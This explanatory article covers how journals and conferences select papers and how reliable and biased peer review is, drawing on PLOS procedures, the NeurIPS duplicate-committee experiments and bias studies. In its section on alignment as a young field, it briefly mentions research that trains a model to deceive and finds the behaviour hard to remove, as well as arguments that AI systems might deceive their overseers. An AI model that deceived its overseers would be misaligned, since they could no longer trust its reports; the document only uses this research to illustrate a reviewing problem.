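# Editorial selection and peer review in AI alignment and other young research fields

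## How does a journal decide what to publish?

Editorial selection is how journals and conferences choose which research to publish. In most fields it now relies on peer review, in which other researchers assess the work, usually before publication. Universities and funders treat publications in these venues as evidence of ability, so editors' choices affect who gets jobs and grants as well as what researchers read.

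AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals and values that their designers or users intend. Its researchers have not agreed on which problems matter most or what would count as solving them. Since October 2026 they have been able to submit work to a journal for the field, the Alignment Journal. Its editors face the same choices as editors elsewhere, but with less agreement among researchers to guide them.

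### From submission to appeal

Procedures differ between journals. PLOS ONE, an open-access journal that takes papers from more than two hundred subject areas, is a useful example because it publishes detailed rules. According to its *Editorial and Peer Review Process*, staff first check a new manuscript for ethical approval, financial disclosures, competing interests and deposited data, and can return it to the authors if information is missing. They then pass it to an action editor, who runs the review of that submission. At PLOS ONE, the action editor is an editorial board member with relevant expertise.

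From this point on, the action editor has most of the discretion and can refuse the paper without sending it to reviewers (a desk rejection) or invite outside experts to report on it. PLOS ONE desk-rejected 31% of submissions in the first half of 2023, up from 22% in the previous half-year. These are the latest figures in its *Journal Information*.

If the paper goes out for review, the action editor picks the reviewers and decides how many reports to get. Most PLOS ONE papers have two reviewers, who typically get ten days. Authors may ask to exclude particular reviewers, and the journal respects the request unless it would interfere with a thorough assessment. PLOS ONE uses single-blind review, in which the reviewers know who wrote the paper, but the authors do not learn who reviewed it unless a reviewer chooses to sign. The journal shows the authors' names so that editors and reviewers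 can spot conflicts of interest. In double-blind review, neither side knows who the other is, which is meant to stop the authors' fame or obscurity from swaying the verdict.

Reviewers' reports are advice to the editor. PLOS's *Assessing reviews and making decisions*, the publisher's guidance for action editors, says that reviewers often disagree and that editors should weigh each comment by the reviewer's expertise. Editors may not alter a report, but they may tell authors which parts of it to disregard. They then accept the paper, reject it, or ask for a minor or major revision. An editor can reject a paper alone but can accept one only after outside review.

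Authors have 45 days to revise. The new version normally returns to the same action editor, who may consult the reviewers again or decide alone. PLOS asks the editor to finish within two rounds of revision. In the first half of 2023, the median accepted paper took 188 days from submission to acceptance. Rejected authors can appeal in writing, answering the criticisms point by point, and the decision on the appeal is final. Some journals limit appeals further. PLOS Biology's *Editorial and Peer Review Process* restricts them to significant factual errors and documented competing interests, and only where correcting the problem would change the outcome. Authors cannot appeal there because they disagree about how interesting the work is.

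### How outside review became the norm

For most of the history of scientific journals, editors could select papers without reviewers and not lose standing. Henry Oldenburg, secretary of the Royal Society of London, launched the *Philosophical Transactions* in 1665 as a private venture. Moxham and Fyfe (2017), in *The Royal Society and the Prehistory of Peer Review, 1665-1965*, found that he worked hard to secure enough material and only occasionally consulted anyone else about it. The Society took over the journal in 1752, after John Hill, who had failed to become a fellow, published a mocking review of its weakest papers. A committee then voted on each paper by secret ballot, in principle without discussion, which protected the Society's officers from attacks on their personal judgement.

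Written reports became routine at the Society in 1832. In *Peer Review*, the historian Baldwin (2020) traces them to a proposal by the polymath William Whewell that two fellows sign and publish a joint report on each paper. Whewell and the mathematician John Lubbock disagreed so sharply about the first paper that they struggled to write a report both would sign. The Society soon stopped publishing reports and kept them as confidential advice.

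Other institutions handled submissions differently. The Académie des Sciences in Paris founded its *Comptes rendus* in 1835 and did without outside reports so that it could publish quickly. *Nature* had no systematic outside review until 1973, Baldwin says in *The Rise of Peer Review* (2018), an interview with The Scholarly Kitchen. In 1936, the editor of *Physical Review* sent Albert Einstein an anonymous expert's comments on his manuscript. Einstein replied that he had not authorised anyone to show it to specialists before it was printed, and that he would publish elsewhere.

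The growing number of papers explains part of the later change. In the 1950s the editorial board of *Science* complained about the hours it spent reviewing and began to send papers out. But Baldwin argues that workload cannot explain why outside review became a mark of legitimacy, and she points to public money. United States federal spending on research rose 25-fold between 1948 and 1953, and in the mid-1970s members of Congress attacked National Science Foundation grants as frivolous and the agency's review process as a sham. At hearings in 1975 scientists defended review by colleagues as indispensable, and "peer review", a term Americans had first used for physicians' evaluation of one another, became the usual name for it. In 1989 editors of *The Lancet* were still objecting that Americans asked too much of peer review, but by the 1990s few journals anywhere resisted it. The expectation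 that a new journal will use outside review is thus about fifty years old. On Baldwin's account, it grew out of a dispute over who should control research funds, without anyone first showing that review picks the right papers.

### Four jobs

People who praise or criticise selection often have different jobs in mind, and a procedure can do one of them well and another badly.

The public most readily associates peer review with catching errors. Reviewers look for faulty methods and for conclusions that go beyond the data, but they usually work from the manuscript alone, and their checks are limited. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, does not require its reviewers to read supplementary material such as data and source code. Its review form lets them say they are "fairly confident" in their assessment while stating that they did not check the mathematics carefully.

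Improving papers is a separate service, and even rejected authors can benefit from it. George Gabriel Stokes, a long-serving secretary of the Royal Society, regularly passed reviewers' remarks on to authors. Moxham and Fyfe describe how reviewers of his time criticized padded introductions and speculative conclusions.

Certification is a signal, readable by outsiders, that a venue has judged a work to meet its standard. A hiring committee or government department that cannot assess a proof can still see where it was published. American Scientist's *After Peer Review* (2025) argues that the main value of peer review is trust among researchers, which extends to trust in policy decisions. Publication can also come to serve as certification against a venue's wishes. From 1752 to 1957, every part of the *Philosophical Transactions* carried a notice that the Royal Society did not answer for the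 certainty of the facts in it. Cambridge Core Blog's *What was the function of early peer review?* (2018) recounts that authors still treated acceptance as a mark of prestige.

Selection also directs readers' attention. Researchers can't read every paper, and a short table of contents helps them decide where to start. It becomes less helpful as it gets longer, even if all the papers in it are sound.

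### Correctness and importance

Journals differ most openly over whether a paper must be important as well as sound. At PLOS Biology, which seeks exceptional work, staff editors screen each submission for originality and significance before any reviewer sees it. They give 80% of research submissions an initial decision within a week, and may reject a sound study because it matters too little to the field. Editors at PLOS ONE, which has the same publisher, check whether the methods, statistics and ethics are in order and whether the data support the conclusions. The journal instructs them in capital letters not to consider novelty, and it welcomes replications and negative results. PeerJ's *Editorial Criteria* likewise base judgements on soundness and not on importance.

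The argument for judging only correctness is that importance is hard to predict. PLOS ONE argued in 2017 that an editor's opinion about likely impact can delay work that later proves to be of major significance, and that readers can judge importance for themselves after publication. The drawback is that readers learn from acceptance only that a paper passed a technical check. Many submissions fail even that check. PLOS ONE accepted 48% of the papers submitted in the first half of 2020 and 31% of those submitted in the first half of 2023, though the drop could reflect either a stricter check or weaker submissions.

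### Two ways to be wrong

An editor can err by accepting weak work or by rejecting good work. Baldwin reports that critics blame peer review for both errors. They point to papers in prominent journals that were later discredited, and they say reviewers favour safe projects over innovative ones.

A journal can make two mistakes, publishing a weak paper or rejecting a good one. Reducing one tends to increase the other because reviewers judge quality imperfectly. Suppose that 30 of 100 submissions are good and 70 are weak, and that each reviewer recommends a good paper 70% of the time and a weak one 30% of the time, independently of other reviewers. These figures are invented to illustrate how different decision rules change the results when reviewers are equally fallible.

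| Rule for accepting | Good papers accepted (of 30) | Weak papers accepted (of 70) |
|---|---|---|
| The only reviewer recommends it | 21 | 21 |
| Both of two reviewers recommend it | 15 | 6 |
| At least one of two reviewers recommends it | 27 | 36 |
| At least two of three reviewers recommend it | 24 | 15 |

If an editor has two reports and requires both to be favourable, the journal rejects nearly all the weak papers but also half of the good ones. If one favourable report is enough, it accepts almost all the good papers but also more of the weak ones. Following the majority of three reviewers instead of relying on one reduces both kinds of mistake, because the decision uses more information, but it takes three times the labour. The improvement is smaller if reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, because the others are then less likely to outvote a reviewer who is wrong.

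Publishing a bad paper is a more visible mistake than rejecting a good one. Editors hear about it when a paper they published turns out to be wrong. A good paper they rejected may appear elsewhere a year later or never appear, and few people will connect this with the rejection. That gives cautious editors a reason to reject papers when in doubt. A wrongful rejection delays publication by some months if ten journals cover the subject, but it can keep the paper from reaching its audience if only one does.

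### Conferences

Researchers in machine learning, the branch of computer science behind current AI systems, send much of their work to conferences, which choose papers in batches on a fixed schedule. The International Conference on Learning Representations, ICLR (2026), received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 meeting. Some 18,000 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, about four each, and the conference accepted 5,355 papers, or 27.4% of valid submissions. Authors withdrew another 5,042 papers, and the acceptance rate among papers that reached a decision was closer to 39%.

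NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026) set a May 6 deadline for papers and a September 24 date for decisions. Reviewers had about four weeks, from May 29 to June 25. Authors saw their reviews on July 22 and had five days to write a first response, followed by a week of discussion with the reviewers. They could report new results but could not submit a revised paper, and the decision was still based on the original version. A journal editor can ask for another experiment and wait six weeks for it, but a promising conference paper that needs one will often have to be submitted to another venue at the next deadline.

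At NeurIPS, an area chair does the work of the action editor. Under its handbook (2026), the conference uses double-blind review and desk-rejects papers that reveal their authors. Authors may still post a preprint, a paper made public before or without peer review, under their own names, so the blinding depends on reviewers not having already seen it and obeying the instruction not to look for it. Area chairs may overrule unanimous reviewers, but NeurIPS then expects a justification as thorough as a full review. Senior area chairs and program chairs check decisions for consistency as time allows. In 2025, the program chairs examined by hand many, but not all, of the decisions that departed from reviewers' scores, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

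Many reviewers have papers of their own in the same round of submissions. This supplies more reviewers than any journal editor could recruit by invitation, and it lets the organisers penalise those who neglect their duties. NeurIPS withholds the reviews of a late reviewer's own papers until the overdue reviews arrive, and in the worst cases may desk-reject those papers. Reviewers also judge papers that compete with their own for places.

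Machine learning also has journals, which have no submission deadlines, and the distinction between journals and conferences is becoming less clear. NeurIPS (2026) scheduled presentations at its December 2026 meeting for 88 papers that three journals had already accepted. Both journals and conferences generally treat acceptance as archival publication, meaning that the paper becomes the version of record and its authors may not publish the same work in another journal or conference.

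### Alignment as a young field

Alignment is a young field in that its researchers agree on little that a reviewer could take for granted. Some study current language models, training them to behave better or examining their internals to explain their behaviour. Others develop mathematical theories of agents that nobody has built, or arguments about how future systems might deceive their overseers. A proof about an idealised agent, an experiment on a small model and a philosophical argument may all bear on whether an AI system would resist correction, but the field has no accepted way to weigh them against each other.

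Even a test of correctness alone is hard to apply in AI alignment. If researchers deliberately train a model to deceive and then fail to remove the behaviour, two reviewers of their paper may agree on every measurement but disagree about whether the result supports any conclusion about models that nobody trained to deceive. Asking whether the data support the conclusions doesn't resolve this, because that is what the reviewers disagree about. The action editor may in effect have already decided the matter by choosing the reviewers.

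Choosing reviewers is also awkward in practice. Alignment researchers work in universities, AI companies and independent groups, and their incentives differ. A doctoral student needs formal publications, while a company team or an independent group can just post its results online. NeurIPS bars people from reviewing the work of anyone who has shared an employer or a research paper with them in the past three years. Alignment is a small field, so an alignment journal that adopted the same rule would exclude many of the people best able to judge a given submission.

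## How reliably do reviewers recognise good work?

No independent measure of a paper's quality exists when an editor has to decide, so researchers have had to test reviewers indirectly. Some have sent the same papers to two sets of reviewers to see whether the verdicts match. Others have planted errors in manuscripts to see which reviewers find them, or waited several years and counted citations.

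### Two committees, the same papers

The most direct test of consistency comes from the 2014 NeurIPS conference, whose program chairs picked about 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random and had two separate committees review each one. They divided the reviewers between the committees at random, and the area chairs by hand so that both committees covered the same expertise. The conference accepted a paper if either committee did. The chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) that 166 papers completed the process. Both committees accepted 22 papers, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43 (25.9%).

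That rate was close to what people had expected. Cortes had guessed 25% and Lawrence 20%, and the median guess in an online forecast was around 30%. But the same result surprised researchers when they looked at it from an accepted author's point of view.

Suppose two committees review the same papers, each accepts a share *a*, and they disagree on a share *d*. Because they accept the same number, half of the disagreements are papers that the first committee accepted and the second rejected. These make up *d*/2 of all papers, so the second committee rejects a share *d*/(2*a*) of the papers the first accepted. In 2014, one committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, for an average *a* of 0.262. With *d* at 0.259, each committee rejected about 49% of the papers the other accepted.

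Setting *a* to 0.225, roughly the acceptance rate of the whole conference, gives a higher figure of nearly 58%. Much of the discussion at the time used that rate, but it does not belong in the formula because the committees in the experiment accepted a larger share of their papers than the conference did overall.

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment as program chairs in 2021, when the conference had 9,122 submissions (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, 2023). They chose a tenth of the papers at random, gave each one two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, and split these people at random into two committees, each with its own copy of the paper. Neither committee knew about the other copy. The results cover the 882 papers still under review when authors first saw their reviews.

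| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by only one | 43 | 203 |
| Average acceptance rate, *a* | 26.2% | 22.7% |
| Disagreement, *d* | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement by chance, 2*a*(1−*a*) | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| One committee's acceptances refused by the other, *d*/(2*a*) | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| The same by chance, 1−*a* | 73.8% | 77.3% |

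The chance figures are the disagreement rates expected if each committee had accepted the same share of papers at random. Beygelzimer and colleagues round the 2014 acceptance rate to 25%, which puts chance disagreement at 37.5%. The real committees disagreed about a third less often than chance. In both years, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the other committee had decided.

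The 2014 estimate is rough because each committee accepted so few papers. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that a second committee would keep between 38% and 62% of the papers the first accepted. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) calculates a range of 43% to 55% for 2021.

One feature of the 2021 design may have raised the measured rate of disagreement, and another lowered it. The chairs asked authors to respond to both sets of reviews, but in 50 cases authors commented only on the copy with the higher scores. This could have created disagreement, although only two of those 50 papers were accepted. The 882 papers also include 118 that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews, and these count as agreement. Without them, the committees disagreed on 26.6% of papers. The figure of one half stays the same, because it depends only on the papers that at least one committee accepted.

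Many of the splits were close calls. Area chairs could mark a recommendation as one that might move up or down a category. Disagreement in 2021 drops from 23% to 16% if the committees are counted as agreeing when one rejected a paper and the other only just accepted it, or when one accepted a paper and the other only just rejected it. The program chairs also showed area chairs the other committee's reviews and asked what had happened. In 48% of the answers, the area chairs called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. But some splits arose because one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions.

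Being more selective would not have made the committees' decisions more consistent. NeurIPS picks a few accepted papers for talks or other special attention. One committee picked 29 of the duplicated papers and the other picked 25, with only three in common. If the conference had accepted only these papers, the committees' agreement would have been 8% better than chance, compared with 35% for the actual decisions. Accepting about a third of submissions instead of a quarter would have left the 35% figure unchanged.

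Submissions to NeurIPS grew more than fivefold between the two experiments, and many researchers believed that this had made review noisier. Beygelzimer and colleagues found no sign that it had. Nobody has run a third experiment, but Huang has tried to estimate how often two committees would disagree at another conference, ICLR. Huang fitted a statistical model to the public review scores of 36,113 papers submitted for the 2017 to 2025 meetings, then used it to simulate two committees for each paper. The simulated committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers, with no robust trend over the nine years. The true rate may be higher. When Huang tested the model against the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, with four reviewers per committee, it predicted 21.9% disagreement, but the real rate was 26.6%. In the simulations, increasing the number of reviewers from two to four lowered disagreement by only five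 to eight percentage points.

### How far individual reviewers agree

Individual reviewers agree with each other less than committees do, because a committee's decision combines several opinions. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, pooled 48 studies of 19,443 manuscripts and found an average intraclass correlation of 0.34. This is the share of the variation in ratings that reviewers have in common, so about two thirds of the variation came from reviewers rating the same manuscript differently. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on verdicts such as "accept" or "reject", on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It averaged 0.17, compared with about 0.35 for the decisions of the 2021 NeurIPS committees. Larger studies tended to find less agreement, and Bornmann and colleagues concluded that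 the high figures were less credible.

Kappa can be misleading when most verdicts are the same. If two reviewers each recommend half of all papers, a kappa of 0.17 means they agree on about 58% of them. If they each reject 90%, the same kappa means they agree on 85%, since they would agree on 82% by chance. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal*, a study of the German journal *Deutsches Ärzteblatt International*, uses an alternative statistic to argue that peer review is more reliable than kappa has suggested. The journal's reviewers agreed substantially about acceptance, though not about rejection.

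This is a fair point about the statistic, but it should give little reassurance to an author with a good paper. Of every 100 papers, the two reviewers who reject 90% and agree on 85% recommend ten each and disagree on 15. By the formula above, each would reject three quarters of the papers that the other recommended.

More recent data from computer science conferences show a similar pattern. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) used reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences to compare how independent reviewers ranked pairs of papers. The reviewers agreed on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Different people scored the two papers in a pair, and some were stricter than others, which lowers the figure somewhat.

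Differences in leniency are a fairly small part of the problem, though. Cortes and Lawrence modelled each 2014 score as the sum of a quality that all reviewers perceive, the individual reviewer's general leniency, and that reviewer's own opinion of the paper. They estimated the variances of these components at 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, respectively. An organiser can correct for leniency by comparing a reviewer's scores across papers, but about half of the remaining variance is opinion that the other reviewers do not share. In a simulation with three such reviewers per paper, a second committee accepted about 62% of the papers that the first had accepted. The real committees agreed somewhat less, but the difference was within the margin of error. Adding reviewers raised the simulated figure, with diminishing returns.

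Part of the disagreement comes from reviewers noticing different things. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, broke the public reviews from the 2021 experiment into separate claims and matched them across committees. Only a third of the claims from one committee's reviewers also came up in the other committee. They estimate that a single reviewer raises about 6% of the issues that a large pool would eventually raise. They also used a language model to check concrete criticisms against the papers and found that the paper clearly refuted 18% of them. That share may be too high, because they used the final versions, in which authors could already have fixed the problems reviewers raised.

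### Planted errors

Two reviewers can agree and both be wrong, so agreement doesn't show that their reviews are accurate. Researchers can test accuracy by planting errors in a paper and checking whether reviewers find them, though this only measures how well reviewers find mistakes.

The best-known trials took place at the BMJ, a general medical journal. In 1998 Godlee and colleagues reported sending 420 reviewers a paper with eight weaknesses inserted. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two. Hiding the authors' identities from reviewers made no difference to how many weaknesses they found, and neither did requiring them to sign their reports.

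Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, tested 607 BMJ reviewers on three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors in its methods. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Some received face-to-face training or a self-teaching package between papers, but this had only a slight effect.

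These counts measure what reviewers wrote down, which can be less than what they saw. The BMJ sent reviewers a paper with eight planted errors. One reviewer, Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care, recalled in a letter to Times Higher Education that she had told the journal the paper would probably never be publishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered a fuller report if the editors wanted one. They did not ask for one. A reviewer like this does badly on a count of errors found, even though an editor would have had all the information needed to reject the paper.

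Greenhalgh's objection probably explains some of the low counts, but not those of the reviewers who did not recommend rejection. In the trial by Schroter and colleagues, these reviewers found fewer errors than those who recommended rejection. The error that reviewers caught most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, which can invalidate a clinical trial. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection pointed it out, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

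Several reviewers together will catch more errors than one. If each finds a third of nine major errors, three reviewers will together find about six, or fewer if they tend to catch the same ones. These were also clinical papers with conventional designs, and medicine has fairly settled rules about what counts as an error in such papers.

### Do decisions predict influence?

Most venues also ask reviewers whether a paper is important. The usual way to check that judgement is to count citations some years later.

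Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence compared reviewers' average quality scores with the papers' citations. For the 414 papers presented there, they found no significant correlation (0.05). They also looked for the 1,264 rejected papers and found 680, 427 of which had appeared at other venues. Among these the correlation was weak but clearly above zero (0.22). They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

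The contrast may be partly statistical, because nearly all the accepted papers had scored well and a correlation usually shrinks when one of the two quantities varies little. Still, the scores did not help predict which accepted papers would be influential, and the most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Reviewers' answers about whether they expected a paper to have a major impact predicted influence slightly better (a correlation of 0.16), and their confidence in their own reviews predicted it better still (0.25). Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, which other researchers find easier to use and cite.

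Larger datasets show a more consistent link between reviews and later citations. Card and DellaVigna (2017), in *What do Editors Maximize?*, studied submissions to four leading economics journals. According to *What does peer review know?*, Clancy's survey of this research, their data covered about 30,000 submissions, and papers with better reviews went on to collect more citations, even among those the journals rejected. Clancy also describes work by Li and Agha on more than 100,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health, in which a top-scoring proposal was about twice as likely to lead to an extremely highly cited paper as one at the tenth percentile of funded proposals. Reviewers therefore have some ability to predict influence, but it takes a lot of data to detect. In a smaller sample of 167 articles from the *American Sociological Review*, review scores had no significant relationship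 with citations.

Siler, Lee and Bero (2014), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three elite medical journals, the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *BMJ* and *The Lancet*. The journals accepted 62. Of the 946 they rejected, 757 were later published elsewhere (*Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance*, Physics Today). On average, accepted papers were cited more than rejected ones, and papers rejected after review were cited more than desk-rejected ones. Siler and colleagues judged that editors and reviewers had generally made good decisions. But the journals had rejected all 14 of the most-cited papers, 12 of them without review.

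That last result is not evidence that the three journals did worse than chance. They had accepted only 62 of the 819 papers that eventually appeared, or about one in 13. If their choices had been unrelated to later citations, we would expect them to have accepted about one of the top 14 papers, with roughly a one in three chance of none. But editors who were very good at spotting the most influential papers would have accepted several of the 14, and these editors accepted none, though Clancy notes that they did accept the paper in 15th place. The editors rejected 12 of the 14 without sending them to outside reviewers, so those mistakes, if they were mistakes, were the editors' alone. Some of the papers may also have suited a specialist journal better.

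Citations are a poor measure of quality. Researchers cite papers they disagree with, and a widely used method can collect thousands of citations while a sound result in a small field collects ten. Cortes and Lawrence note that citations do not capture use in industry or effects on public policy. An alignment paper that persuaded one AI company to change how it trains its models might have few citations. Statsguy's *Does peer review fail to spot outstanding research?* similarly criticises commentary on the three medical journals for treating highly cited papers as groundbreaking. Noise in citation counts also tends to push their correlation with reviewers' judgements towards zero, so reviewers may be better judges than a low correlation implies.

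Publication itself also affects citations. A paper in *The Lancet* reaches more readers than it would in a specialist journal, so accepted papers would probably be cited more even if editors chose at random. This makes citation comparisons between accepted and rejected papers hard to interpret. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* reports that articles in the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation* averaged 34.4 citations, while manuscripts it rejected that were later published in other journals averaged 13.7. The gap could come from good selection or from a larger readership.

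A better comparison is between papers published in the same journal. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, a study of ecology journals, compared manuscripts that one journal had rejected with the other papers in the journal that finally published them. The rejected manuscripts averaged only 40% as many citations as the median paper there. Readers of the second journal usually can't tell that another journal rejected a paper, so the earlier rejection seems to reflect something about the paper itself. This is fairly good evidence that selection contains information about later influence, whether or not influence is the right goal.

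### What disagreement can mean

Reviewers can judge well and still disagree. In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, a synthesis of 52 published experiments on peer review, Boudreau (2026) argues that we should expect specialists to disagree because their training leads them to notice different features of a paper. An editor who sends a clinical trial to a statistician and a physician wants two different reports. If the statistician objects to the analysis and the physician admires the question, their disagreement will count as a failure in a study of agreement, even though the editor has learned more than from two statisticians who agreed.

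Cortes and Lawrence add that consistency would be easy to achieve and worth little on its own. Two committees that accepted papers based only on their number of references would agree perfectly. Since any procedure makes mistakes, they see some advantage in mistakes that vary, because the same type of paper is then not rejected every time. This helps only if authors can submit elsewhere.

Differing priorities cannot fully explain the disagreement, because reviewers also disagree when they answer the same narrow question. *Structured peer review*, a report on a pilot at 23 Elsevier journals, gives the rate at which reviewers of 107 manuscripts agreed on each of a set of fixed questions. They agreed most often about the manuscript's flow and structure (72%), and least often about whether the data supported the conclusions (53%) and whether the statistics were appropriate and well described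 (52%). These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement. Reviewers would therefore still disagree at a journal that, like PLOS ONE, asks them to judge soundness and not importance, even though soundness is supposed to be the more objective criterion.

Some disagreement between reviewers may be unavoidable. In a survey run alongside the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, people who had co-written several papers disagreed on which was better about a third of the time, even though they knew the work far better than any reviewer could. Authors with one accepted and one rejected paper ranked the rejected one higher about as often.

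Defenders of peer review also say that it separates the extremes better than the middle. Boudreau concludes from the experiments that it filters out unacceptable work more reliably than it ranks good work. The 2021 NeurIPS decisions do not show this, because the committees did equally well on rejections and acceptances when measured against chance, as the arithmetic guarantees. A paper that one committee rejected had an 85% chance of rejection by the other, while an accepted paper had only a 49% chance of a second acceptance. But a committee that rejected 77% of papers by lot would also reject 77% of the other committee's rejects, and would accept only 23% of the papers the other accepted.

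Better evidence that reviewers struggle to choose among the strongest papers comes from NeurIPS. There was almost no agreement on which papers to single out for special attention, and the 2014 scores predicted citations only among rejected papers. By contrast, Clancy reports that grant reviewers' scores at the National Institutes of Health distinguished the very best proposals from good ones better than they distinguished good ones from average ones. This weakness is therefore reasonably well supported for machine learning conferences, but it may not hold for peer review in general.

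Neither NeurIPS experiment reported separate results for alignment papers. Boudreau expects reviewers to disagree more in fields with fewer shared methods and standards, because small differences in their backgrounds matter more there. If that is right, two committees of alignment researchers would probably disagree more often than the NeurIPS committees did, even if every reviewer were competent and careful.

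## Whose work do editors and reviewers favour?

Random mistakes by reviewers tend to even out over an author's career, but bias affects the same people each time. Bias is hard to prove, because a journal's records show whose papers it accepted but not how good they were. Suppose a journal accepts 30% of submissions from famous universities and 15% of the rest. Its reviewers may be favouring famous names, or the famous universities may be sending better papers. Equal acceptance rates wouldn't rule out bias, since one group may have had to submit stronger work to reach the same rate.

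Researchers have two main ways of holding quality fixed. They can show reviewers the same paper under different names, so that any systematic difference in the verdicts must come from the name. Or they can compare how many citations equally rated papers later receive. If women's papers receive more citations on average than men's papers with the same ratings, reviewers seem to have demanded more of the women. But this only follows if citations measure quality equally well for both groups.

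### The same paper under different names

For *Peer-review practices of psychological journals* (1982), Peters and Ceci took 12 articles by researchers at prestigious American departments, each published in a different well-regarded psychology journal. With the original authors' permission, they made small changes to the titles, abstracts and introductions, replaced the names and institutions with invented ones, and submitted each article to the journal that had published it. Three journals noticed the resubmission. The other nine reviewed the articles as new work and rejected eight, often citing serious flaws in the methods.

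*A multi-disciplinary perspective on emergent and future innovations in peer review*, a literature survey, describes Peters and Ceci's study as the most famous evidence of bias against authors, but also as widely criticised. One weakness is that Peters and Ceci did not resubmit any articles under the original names for comparison. The journals normally rejected about 80% of submissions, so if their second verdicts had been unrelated to the first, there would have been a 44% chance of eight or more rejections out of nine. The chance would have been only 2% if the journals had been as consistent as the 2021 NeurIPS committees, each of which rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. So either the obscure names hurt the articles, or psychology journals were less consistent than NeurIPS, or both.

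Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, ran a cleaner test. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known younger researcher, had written a finance paper together. They and four colleagues submitted it to the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* and invited 3,300 researchers to review it, showing each of them Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name. The rates at which researchers agreed to review come from *Pandora's Box*, a later summary of the experiment.

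| Author shown | Agreed to review | Recommended rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | 38.5% | 23% |
| None | 30.7% | 48% |
| Inoua | 28.5% | 65% |

Smith's admirers may have been more willing to review his paper, which could have distorted the verdicts. The team therefore also gave one of the three versions at random to each reviewer who had agreed to review without seeing an author's name.

The reviewers were judging the same paper, so a gap of 42 percentage points in rejections is strong evidence that authors' names matter. It is a less useful guide to how much they usually matter, because the study used only one paper and the contrast between the authors was extreme. Smith had about 54,000 citations and Inoua had 42.

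A reviewer could defend taking the author's name into account, because nobody checks every step of a paper and an author's record is some evidence that the unchecked steps are sound. But editors and readers can often see the name for themselves. If a reviewer rates the paper higher because of the name, and the editor then gives the author the benefit of the doubt, reputation counts twice. Huber and colleagues conclude that double-blind review is a minimum requirement for an unbiased process.

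Better evidence on ordinary papers comes from a computer science conference on web search and data mining. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, randomly split the conference's reviewers into two pools, only one of which could see authors' names and affiliations. Nearly all of the 500 papers received two reviews from each pool. The researchers used the blinded reviewers' scores as a measure of quality and tested whether the other reviewers were more likely to recommend acceptance when a paper had well-known authors.

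When reviewers could see authors' names, a famous author multiplied the odds of a positive recommendation by 1.63, an author at a top-50 university by 1.58, and an author at Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook by 2.10. A 30% chance of a positive recommendation would rise to about 41%, 40% and 47% respectively. Seeing names did not make reviewers more generous overall, since average scores were nearly the same with and without them.

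Authors' names also affected which papers reviewers wanted to review. Reviewers at this conference bid for papers before receiving their assignments. Those who could see authors' names bid on 19.9 papers on average, against 24.9 for those who could not, and their bids leaned towards papers from top universities and companies. An unknown author may therefore get less interested or less expert reviewers.

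These estimates probably reflect some real differences in quality. Two blinded reviewers' scores for the same paper had a correlation of only 0.38, so the scores were a rough measure of quality. If famous authors' papers were better in ways that the blinded reviewers missed, reviewers who saw the names would tend to rate those papers higher even if they ignored the names. The experiment also ended before reviewers discussed the papers, so it cannot show how many final decisions the names would have changed.

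Other experiments have found effects of different sizes. Tomkins and colleagues describe a study by Okike and others in which an orthopaedics journal sent reviewers a fabricated paper attributed to two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. Among the 119 people who completed reviews, those who saw the names had about three times the odds of giving a positive verdict. In an earlier experiment, the economist Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 papers at the *American Economic Review* to single-blind or double-blind review and found no significant difference for authors at the top or bottom institutions. Authors at middle-ranking institutions did better when reviewers could see who they were.

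### Do prominent authors face a higher bar?

Citation evidence, taken at face value, suggests instead that reviewers demanded more of prominent authors. In the 2020 version of their study of four leading economics journals, Card and DellaVigna found that papers by highly published authors collected more citations than other authors' papers that had received the same reviewer recommendations, even after allowing for the effect of publication itself on citations.

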